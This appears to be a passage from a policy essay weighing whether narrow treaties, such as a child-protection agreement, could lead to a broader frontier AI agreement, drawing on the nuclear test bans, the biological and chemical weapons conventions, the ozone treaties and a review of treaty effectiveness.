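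In child protection, a government and a company usually want to catch the same person. American police do not have to worry that Spain is secretly helping a man who uploaded an abuse image. Under a frontier AI agreement, the government that controls access to the evidence might be the one violating the agreement, and it could use its intelligence services to hide that.

Verification of a frontier AI agreement can also tolerate far fewer misses than hash matching can. If hash matching misses 1% of known abuse images, the other 99% can still lead police to offenders and children. But the 1% of a large data center's work that inspectors miss may include the one training run that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

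Child-safety systems do not verify that governments keep their treaty promises. NCMEC knows how many reports it sends to each country, but a report is only the start of a police investigation. A new treaty could require each government to publish how many reports it received, how many it investigated and how many led police to a child. Other governments could compare the number received with NCMEC's records, which would provide modest verification without inspectors. Governments might still object, since some would have to admit that their police had opened very few cases.

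### What could carry over

Legal access for testers is the best candidate for reuse in frontier AI agreements. Testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack raises a similar problem to child-safety testing, because a successful test may produce something the tester has no right to possess or pass on. Governments could use the same procedure to approve testers, set conditions, secure the results and withdraw approval from people who break the rules.

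Ministers can change the list of offenses to which the British act's testing defense applies, so they might add offenses involving other dangerous material without a new act. But Parliament wrote these provisions for obscene and abusive images, and a court might not let ministers extend them to pathogens. The change would also only protect testers from prosecution. They would still need experts in biology, and they would need the developer's cooperation to test a model that the public cannot use.

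Incident reporting could also carry over, mainly as lessons about what goes wrong. More than a tenth of the technology industry's CyberTipline reports in 2025 lacked enough information to show where the offense had happened. NCMEC named Amazon's AI services, Character Technologies and xAI among the companies whose reports often had this problem, but it has since seen major improvements from Amazon and xAI. An alert system for frontier AI, such as the US-China channel, would also need to specify what a useful report contains, including whether the model is still running.

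Reports of child trafficking more than quadrupled in the first full year after the REPORT Act required them, so the earlier, voluntary figures had probably missed many cases. A low count of AI incidents would likewise not be reassuring if developers reported them only when they chose to. A treaty could require governments to make reporting compulsory, but the AI reporting system would need its own rules about who can see which information. Secrecy in child-safety investigations helps police catch offenders, while governments would want to keep AI security incidents secret for other reasons.

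Trusted laboratories would carry over less well from child safety to frontier AI. The IWF and NCMEC know how to store illegal images, limit who can see them and check one another's labels, and a laboratory that tests image generators would have to do the same. A laboratory that tests frontier AI would also have to protect models worth billions of dollars from foreign spies. The child-safety procedures might be a useful start, as the OPCW's method of testing its laboratories was for work on biological toxins, but the buildings, computers and most of the staff would have to be new.

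Frontier AI inspectors would have some of the same tools without a child-protection treaty. Cryptographic hashes, for example, are already standard in computing. The treaty would help only if it produced something that would not otherwise exist, such as a group of testers whose work several governments already accept.

### What could not

The child-safety system does not count chips. A photo-sharing company can report an abuse image without disclosing how many processors it owns, and the police have no reason to ask. Chip accounting needs factory and shipping records, data center inspections and a way to notice when equipment disappears. A child-protection treaty would not require any of these, even if it included a duty to test models.

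The methods used to find abuse images also wouldn't help much with finding an undeclared training run. Abuse images are usually found because somebody shares them, and each copy gives a company or a hotline another chance to notice. A government could train a model in secret and use it only inside its own agencies, leaving nothing for a hotline to find. Whistleblowers might reveal it, but they would be accusing their own government, which is far more dangerous than reporting a website. A treaty would have to offer them a safe way to contact foreign inspectors, and perhaps asylum.

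Governments that want a narrow treaty to build these abilities would do better to choose a subject closer to that of the broader agreement. For instance, two countries could each register the chips in one data center and let the other's inspectors count them every few months. They would learn how to protect company secrets and how often honest records contain mistakes. Such an agreement would not protect children, and winning public support for it would be much harder, but its inspectors would practice the kind of work a frontier AI agreement would need.

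## Did earlier narrow treaties lead to broader ones? Nuclear tests, biological weapons and ozone

Governments still have to negotiate the broader agreement, even when the narrow one covers a closely related subject. The best-known precedents are the nuclear test bans, the split between biological and chemical weapons, and the ozone treaties. In all three cases, governments named the wider goal early and eventually reached an agreement that went at least part of the way. This took 33 years for nuclear tests, almost 21 for chemical weapons and three for the first widening of the ozone rules. How much the narrow agreements contributed varies widely.

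### From fallout to a full test ban

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from 1953 through 1958. In 1954, fallout from an American test in the Pacific reached a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to a crew member's death. People also worried about radioactive strontium in their food. A study completed in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

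The three governments began negotiating a ban on all tests in October 1958 and suspended their own tests while they talked. They soon got stuck on inspections. Instruments could detect an atmospheric explosion from far away, but an underground explosion can look much like an earthquake on a seismograph. Experts from both sides had concluded that summer that about 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The Americans also wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev thought the inspectors would be spies, and later wrote that they would have discovered how weak his country was.

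The Americans first asked for 20 inspections a year, enough to visit a fifth of the unidentified tremors they expected on Soviet territory. By February 1963 they had come down to seven, while the Soviets said they might accept two or three, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. If the Soviets had hidden ten tests among 100 unidentified tremors and inspectors had picked sites at random, three inspections would have had a 27% chance of reaching at least one test site, seven a 53% chance, and 20 a 90% chance. Real inspectors would have chosen better than at random, so even a small quota might have deterred some cheating.

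When American and British negotiators reached Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev refused to allow even one inspection. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) recounts that the Americans telephoned Soviet geophysicists they knew, who were experts on underground tests, but nobody answered. The negotiators therefore left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspections, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. They finished the text in less than two weeks. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which took effect that October, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space.

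#### Testing moved underground

The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* (1997) gives yearly figures, which include the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs. The last row of the table comes from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

| Period | In the atmosphere or under water | Underground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 through 1963 | 461 | 141 | 602 |
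| 1964 to September 1996 | 69 | 1,377 | 1,446 |
| Since then | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain never tested in the atmosphere again. France and China, which had not signed the treaty, carried out all 69 later atmospheric tests. The treaty did what frightened parents wanted, but it did not slow the arms race. The number of tests worldwide rose from 546 in the ten years through 1963 to 626 in the next ten.

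#### Was a full ban possible in 1963?

Burr and Montford conclude that a full ban was impossible because the two sides never agreed on how inspections would work. Even if Khrushchev had accepted seven inspections a year, President Kennedy would have needed the Senate's approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, wanted to keep testing and doubted that anyone could verify a ban on underground tests. The limited treaty passed by 80 votes to 19 with the Chiefs' grudging support. It would have failed if 15 of the senators in favor had switched sides, and a full ban could easily have lost that many.

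The United States suggested a more limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but the Soviet Union insisted on a comprehensive one until 1963. In 1962 alone, the two countries set off 117 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere or under water. An earlier narrow treaty could have prevented many of them.

The limited treaty probably did not displace a full ban in 1963, but it may have delayed one afterward. Kennedy won over the Joint Chiefs by promising an aggressive program of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Both promises strengthened the people who would oppose a full ban. A government could make a similar bargain over AI, for example by promising developers not to regulate frontier models if they supported a child-protection treaty.

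Kimball and Boese, who work in arms control, also think the treaty reduced public pressure by ending the most visible part of the arms race. They didn't measure this effect, but polls are consistent with it. The historian Paul Boyer noted that 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, and only 16% did by the mid-1960s. But by then the Cuban missile crisis had passed and the Vietnam War was taking over the news, so the treaty can't account for the whole drop.

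#### How the full ban finally came

The three original parties negotiated again from 1977 to 1980 and made considerable progress, but relations collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In August 1988, six countries, including Mexico and Indonesia, tried to amend the 1963 treaty to cover all tests. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* explains that any amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all three original parties. The United States opposed the change, and a conference in January 1991 ended without an amendment.

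The end of the Cold War did more to bring about a full test ban. Russia stopped testing, the United States followed in 1992, and negotiations on a full ban opened in Geneva in January 1994. India blocked consensus on the text in August 1996, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 158 votes to 3, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, an international physicians' group. President Clinton then signed it.

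The nuclear test ban treaty is still not in force. By September 24, 2026, 188 countries had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, but 44 listed countries must all ratify it before it takes effect. Eight of them never have (the United States, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Egypt and Iran), and Russia revoked its 2000 ratification in 2023. The General Assembly vote bypassed India's veto over the text, but the text allows any of the 44 countries, including India, to block the treaty's entry into force.

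Most governments observe the ban anyway, and only North Korea has tested a nuclear weapon this century. That restraint now looks less secure. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that in late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests and threatened to resume American ones. Both countries deny the accusation, and the United States had not resumed testing eleven months later.

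### Seismologists who started before the diplomats

The verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty did not come from the limited treaty of 1963. The 1963 treaty created no organization, and each government monitored the others with its own instruments. The methods for verifying a full ban came largely from a committee of seismologists that no treaty had set up.

The disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts on July 22, 1976, to work out how countries could detect and identify tremors together. Sweden had proposed the group as a way to make some progress while the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether anyone could verify a ban on nuclear tests, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019). The group had no authority to decide whether to ban tests. By March 1986 it had held 21 formal sessions,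 according to a progress report by the Conference on Disarmament (1986).

Seismic monitoring depends on international cooperation. A tremor sends out fast waves and slower ones, and the gap between their arrivals at a station shows how far away the tremor was. If the waves travel at 8 and 4.5 kilometers a second, for example, a station 900 kilometers away records them about 88 seconds apart. Distances from three well-placed stations give the tremor's location. The waves also help distinguish explosions from earthquakes, because an explosion pushes outward in every direction, while in an earthquake rocks slip past each other. A country trying to identify a small tremor therefore wants foreign records, quickly and in a format it can read.

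The group practiced in three worldwide trials, which began in 1984, 1991 and 1995. The World Meteorological Organization, which runs a global network for exchanging weather data, helped with the 1991 trial, and seven countries outside the Geneva conference, including Norway and Austria, sent experts or representatives to that year's session (Conference on Disarmament (1991)). An abstract for *GSETT 3* describes the last trial as "operationally realistic", with rapid collection and processing of data from around the world. *Monitoring a CTBT* (Ringdal (1996)) presented lessons from that trial for the permanent network in January 1996, while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty.

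The treaty provides for 170 seismic stations, about as many as the experts of 1958 had recommended, along with stations that detect sound waves in the air and sea and radioactivity in the air. The network now has about 300 stations of all kinds, according to NORSAR (2025), the Norwegian institute that runs six of them. It detected all six North Korean tests. But it may miss very small explosions, and governments cannot demand on-site inspections until the treaty is in force, so the network alone cannot settle Trump's accusation. It is also short of money, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

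The 1963 treaty helped this work mainly by accident, because it allowed underground testing to continue, which gave seismologists more than a thousand explosions to study. The group needed only a mandate, money from national governments and scientists who would share data. Governments could set up a similar group now to test ways of counting AI chips or checking records of training runs, without first agreeing on a treaty. But the seismologists worked for 20 years before diplomats used their results, and the delay was mostly political.

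### Biological weapons without chemical ones

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but countries could still make and store them. In 1968, Britain proposed dealing with the two separately and starting with biological weapons, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The Soviet Union wanted to keep them together. In July 1969, the chief American negotiator said "we are not clear in our own minds" about a separate treaty, according to the chronology CBW Events.

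That November, President Nixon gave up American biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. Generals had little faith in weapons that took days to work and might infect their own troops, but they had large stocks of chemical weapons and considered those useful. The Soviet Union dropped its objection in 1971, and on August 5 the two countries submitted identical drafts. The General Assembly approved the Biological Weapons Convention in December by 110 votes to none, with one abstention (Tuzmukhamedov). It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975.

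The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Mathews writes in *Reflections of a negotiator on the BTWC Ad Hoc Group* that several states regretted the lack of verification as soon as the talks closed. A party that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Supporters said openly that the treaty was meant to lead to further agreements. Its preamble, in a copy from the National Academies, calls it a "first possible step" toward a ban on chemical weapons. In Article IX, the parties promised to continue negotiating such a ban in good faith but set no deadline.

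#### What the Soviet Union did

The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons program after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. From the early 1970s it built up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the plant. President Boris Yeltsin finally admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

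The treaty may even have made the program more attractive to Soviet planners, who could hope for an advantage over countries that complied. But Nixon had already given up American biological weapons, so the planners might have reasoned the same way without a treaty.

#### Two decades to the chemical treaty

Governments submitted draft chemical weapons treaties in the 1970s, and the United States and the Soviet Union held their own talks from 1976 to 1980, according to UNIDIR's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023). Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. Disagreement over inspections was the main reason for the long delay. The biggest changes came from outside the treaty, when Iraq used chemical weapons on a large scale in the 1980s and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev accepted intrusive inspections in 1987.

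The biological treaty did influence the chemical one, however. It bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that peaceful purposes do not justify, so it covers new germs without anyone having to add them to a list. The chemical treaty defines its weapons by purpose in much the same way. Negotiators had also seen what happened under the biological treaty, which had no inspectors. Article IX of that treaty kept chemical weapons on the agenda and gave diplomats a promise to cite, but a promise to negotiate in good faith did not overcome any government's objection to inspections.

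If governments had insisted on a single treaty for biological and chemical weapons, they would probably have had neither ban until the late 1980s, and until then there would have been no clear rule against possessing biological weapons. The practical loss might have been smaller than it sounds, because the United States had given up its biological weapons anyway and the Soviet Union ignored the ban. A joint treaty in 1993 might also have included biological inspections, since governments were by then ready to let inspectors into chemical factories.

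Governments later tried to add inspections. A special conference agreed in September 1994 to negotiate measures to strengthen the biological treaty (Dando and Whitby, 2025, *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*). After more than six years of talks, the chair had a draft protocol of about 200 pages. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defense laboratories. The other governments did not go ahead without the United States.

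Biological facilities are also harder to inspect than chemical ones. The tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can grow anthrax, and a hidden sample can become a large stock within weeks. A treaty covering both biological and chemical weapons might therefore have failed over biological inspections or left them out. But by 2001 every party to the Biological Weapons Convention already had whatever benefit it offered, so a government that disliked inspections could refuse them without losing that benefit. The same could happen with an AI treaty that governments sign first and plan to verify later.

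### How the ozone rules kept widening

In the 1970s, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments could not agree on limits, so in March 1985 they settled for the Vienna Convention, which committed its parties to research and cooperation but did not require them to cut emissions. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of five CFCs by 1999 and to freeze their use of three halons, which were used to fight fires.

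Supporters of framework conventions can reasonably cite this case, because the 1985 agreement kept governments talking after they had failed to agree on limits. But that agreement covered a single environmental problem, so it was narrow compared with a convention on AI. The Montreal Protocol was even narrower, and governments broadened it within three years.

#### Changing the numbers without a new treaty

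Parties to the protocol can tighten limits on a chemical already on the list by adopting an "adjustment". They try for consensus but can fall back on a two-thirds vote, with extra conditions to protect both rich and developing countries. The adjustment then takes effect automatically, even for a country that voted against it. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* notes, for example, that the 1992 adjustments bind all parties. But adding a chemical requires an amendment, which governments have to ratify, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin explains.

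The parties used both methods quickly. In London in 1990, they agreed to phase out the original CFCs by 2000 instead of halving them. An amendment added ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and the solvent methyl chloroform. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Further adjustments followed in 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018, according to the treaty history in the *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987).

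An AI treaty could divide changes the same way. Limits on training runs, which would need frequent revision, could be changed by adjustment, while new subjects such as research would require ratification. Governments would have to trust the voting rule, since they could be bound by a limit they had opposed. They accepted this for refrigerants partly because science panels reported regularly on the damage to the ozone layer and on which substitutes were ready.

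#### Money for joining and a cost for staying out

China and India expected hundreds of millions of people to buy their first refrigerators, and did not want to pay more for them to solve a problem that rich countries had caused. Developing countries received ten extra years to meet the limits, but many still hesitated to join. *The Montreal protocol must act to prevent global climate change* describes the Multilateral Fund, created in London, as an answer to this reluctance. The fund pays the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals, and rich countries must also transfer the technology on fair terms. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

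The protocol also restricts trade with countries that stay out. Parties may not import the listed chemicals from them, and later rules extended this ban to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. In a hypothetical example, a country exports $100 million of refrigerators a year and would pay $30 million a year to make them without CFCs. It would lose $20 million in sales by staying out if members buy 20% of its exports, but $40 million if they buy 40%, so joining is cheaper only in the second case. Each country that joins increases the sales that the remaining countries would lose by staying out.

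A treaty with too few buyers, such as an AI treaty without the United States and China, would create much less of this pressure.

#### From ozone to climate

The ozone treaty helped create the market for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which many companies used to replace CFCs. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they can warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Small island states proposed controlling HFCs under the protocol in 2009, but India, China and some Gulf states resisted for several years. In October 2016, the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFC use by at least 80% over about three decades, with later starting dates for developing countries. They used the amendment procedure of the 1985 Vienna Convention, according to the official text in the FCDO's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024).

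The Kigali Amendment comes closest to meeting all the conditions set out earlier for the stepping-stone claim. It covers a harm outside the original treaty and uses the same fund, expert panels and national ozone offices. Countries probably agreed to it sooner than they would have without these institutions. The Kyoto Protocol had included HFCs since 1997, but it set no targets for developing countries and did little to limit growth in HFC use.

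The ozone example has limits. The same companies often made both CFCs and HFCs. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, supported international limits by 1986 and expected to sell the substitutes. Some of the early cuts would have happened anyway, because the United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. The ozone treaty never expanded to carbon dioxide, which most of the world economy emits.

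Cheating is also unusually easy to detect. Anyone with the right instruments can measure these gases in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the findings became public. At their 2025 meeting, the parties asked their expert panels for another update on HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant (UNEP).

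### What 224 studies of treaties found

Three famous cases cannot show how treaties usually turn out. In 2022, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first systematic review of research on the effects of treaties among more than two countries. They found 224 quantitative studies, of which about 82 had enough detail to be combined statistically. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with Poirier, they analyzed 53 treaties.

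*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, shipping and security had no measurable benefit on average. Among these treaties, the only design feature linked to better results was enforcement, meaning that a court, committee or other authority can impose a specific penalty, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Treaties with procedures for complaints, oversight or transparency did no better than treaties without them.

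The average result in the review suggests that a light AI treaty, such as an agreement on abuse images that only required governments to file reports, would by itself bring a small benefit or none. The finding on enforcement also supports Downs and colleagues' argument about deep agreements. The ozone treaty, which included trade restrictions, is consistent with that finding too.

Treaties from smaller forums tended to have larger effects, although the evidence was only suggestive. That favors starting with a committed group rather than a child-protection treaty that nearly every state helps to write. Estimated effects were also larger when studies measured from a treaty's signing rather than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that negotiating changes behavior more than the later legal steps do. Another possibility is that governments sign when they are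 already changing their policies.

#### How far to trust the averages

Countries choose which treaties to join, which makes the treaties' effects hard to measure. Suppose ten countries stop a practice and then sign a treaty against it, while ten others continue and stay out. A simple comparison of the two groups would attribute to the treaty a difference that existed before anyone signed. If countries instead join because they have a serious problem, the comparison can underestimate the treaty's effect.

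Political scientists studying the same treaty have disagreed about whether it changed what states did. In 2005, Jana von Stein argued that the states accepting a currency rule of the International Monetary Fund were mostly those that would have complied anyway. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Hopkins disputed her statistical method and replied that a treaty can attract willing states and still change what they do.

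The review linked the Convention on the Rights of the Child to more harm than any other treaty it covered, including an increase in child labor. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic reward and then ignore them. But this result deserves similar caution, because almost every country joined within a few years, so researchers have few non-members for comparison.

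The averages also combine very different treaties. Environmental treaties show no measurable benefit overall, yet countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals they once used. Poirier and Hoffman say the quality and breadth of the research must improve. The studies measure whether treaties achieved their own aims, so they cannot show how often a narrow treaty led to a broader one.

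### The cases side by side

| | Nuclear tests | Biological and chemical weapons | Ozone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agreement | Ban outside the ground, 1963 | Biological ban, 1972 | Convention in 1985, limits on eight chemicals in 1987 |
| Broader goal | Ban on all tests | Ban on chemical weapons too | Ending all serious damage to the ozone layer |
| Time to a broader agreement | 33 years, and still not in force | Almost 21 years | Three years from 1987, and 29 to reach HFCs |
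| What carried over | A public goal, but little machinery | Definition by purpose and a lesson about inspections | Fund, expert panels, voting rules and industry contacts |
| Without the first agreement | More fallout; a full ban was unlikely in 1963 | Probably no biological ban until the late 1980s, perhaps with inspections | Some cuts in rich countries, much slower change elsewhere |

The ozone treaty widened fastest, partly because of its rules. It had a procedure for adjusting its controls, money for reluctant countries and a penalty for staying out. The 1963 test ban treaty gave three governments a veto over any amendment, and the biological weapons treaty relied on a promise of further negotiations. It also helped that substitutes for CFCs were becoming available and cheap, whereas armies had no substitute for nuclear tests until computer simulations improved.

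How successful narrow treaties look depends on which examples are chosen. Supporters would cite ozone and perhaps the cluster munitions ban that followed the landmine treaty, while opponents would cite the 33 years between the test bans. Both would probably leave out the Seabed Treaty of 1971, which bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor. No country had put any there when the treaty was made. Its parties also promised to continue negotiating in good faith, but they have agreed on no further limits in 55 years.

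A fairer test is to choose a period first and then look at what followed. Six arms treaties open to countries worldwide appeared between 1959 and 1972. The Antarctic Treaty grew to cover wildlife and mining, and the 1963 test ban and the Biological Weapons Convention eventually had broader successors. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but no treaty has since banned other weapons there. The nuclear powers have not agreed to disarm under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the talks that followed the Seabed Treaty produced no further agreement. By this rough count, three of the six led to something broader. Several of these classifications are debatable, and in at least two of those three cases the end of the Cold War may have mattered more than the earlier treaty.
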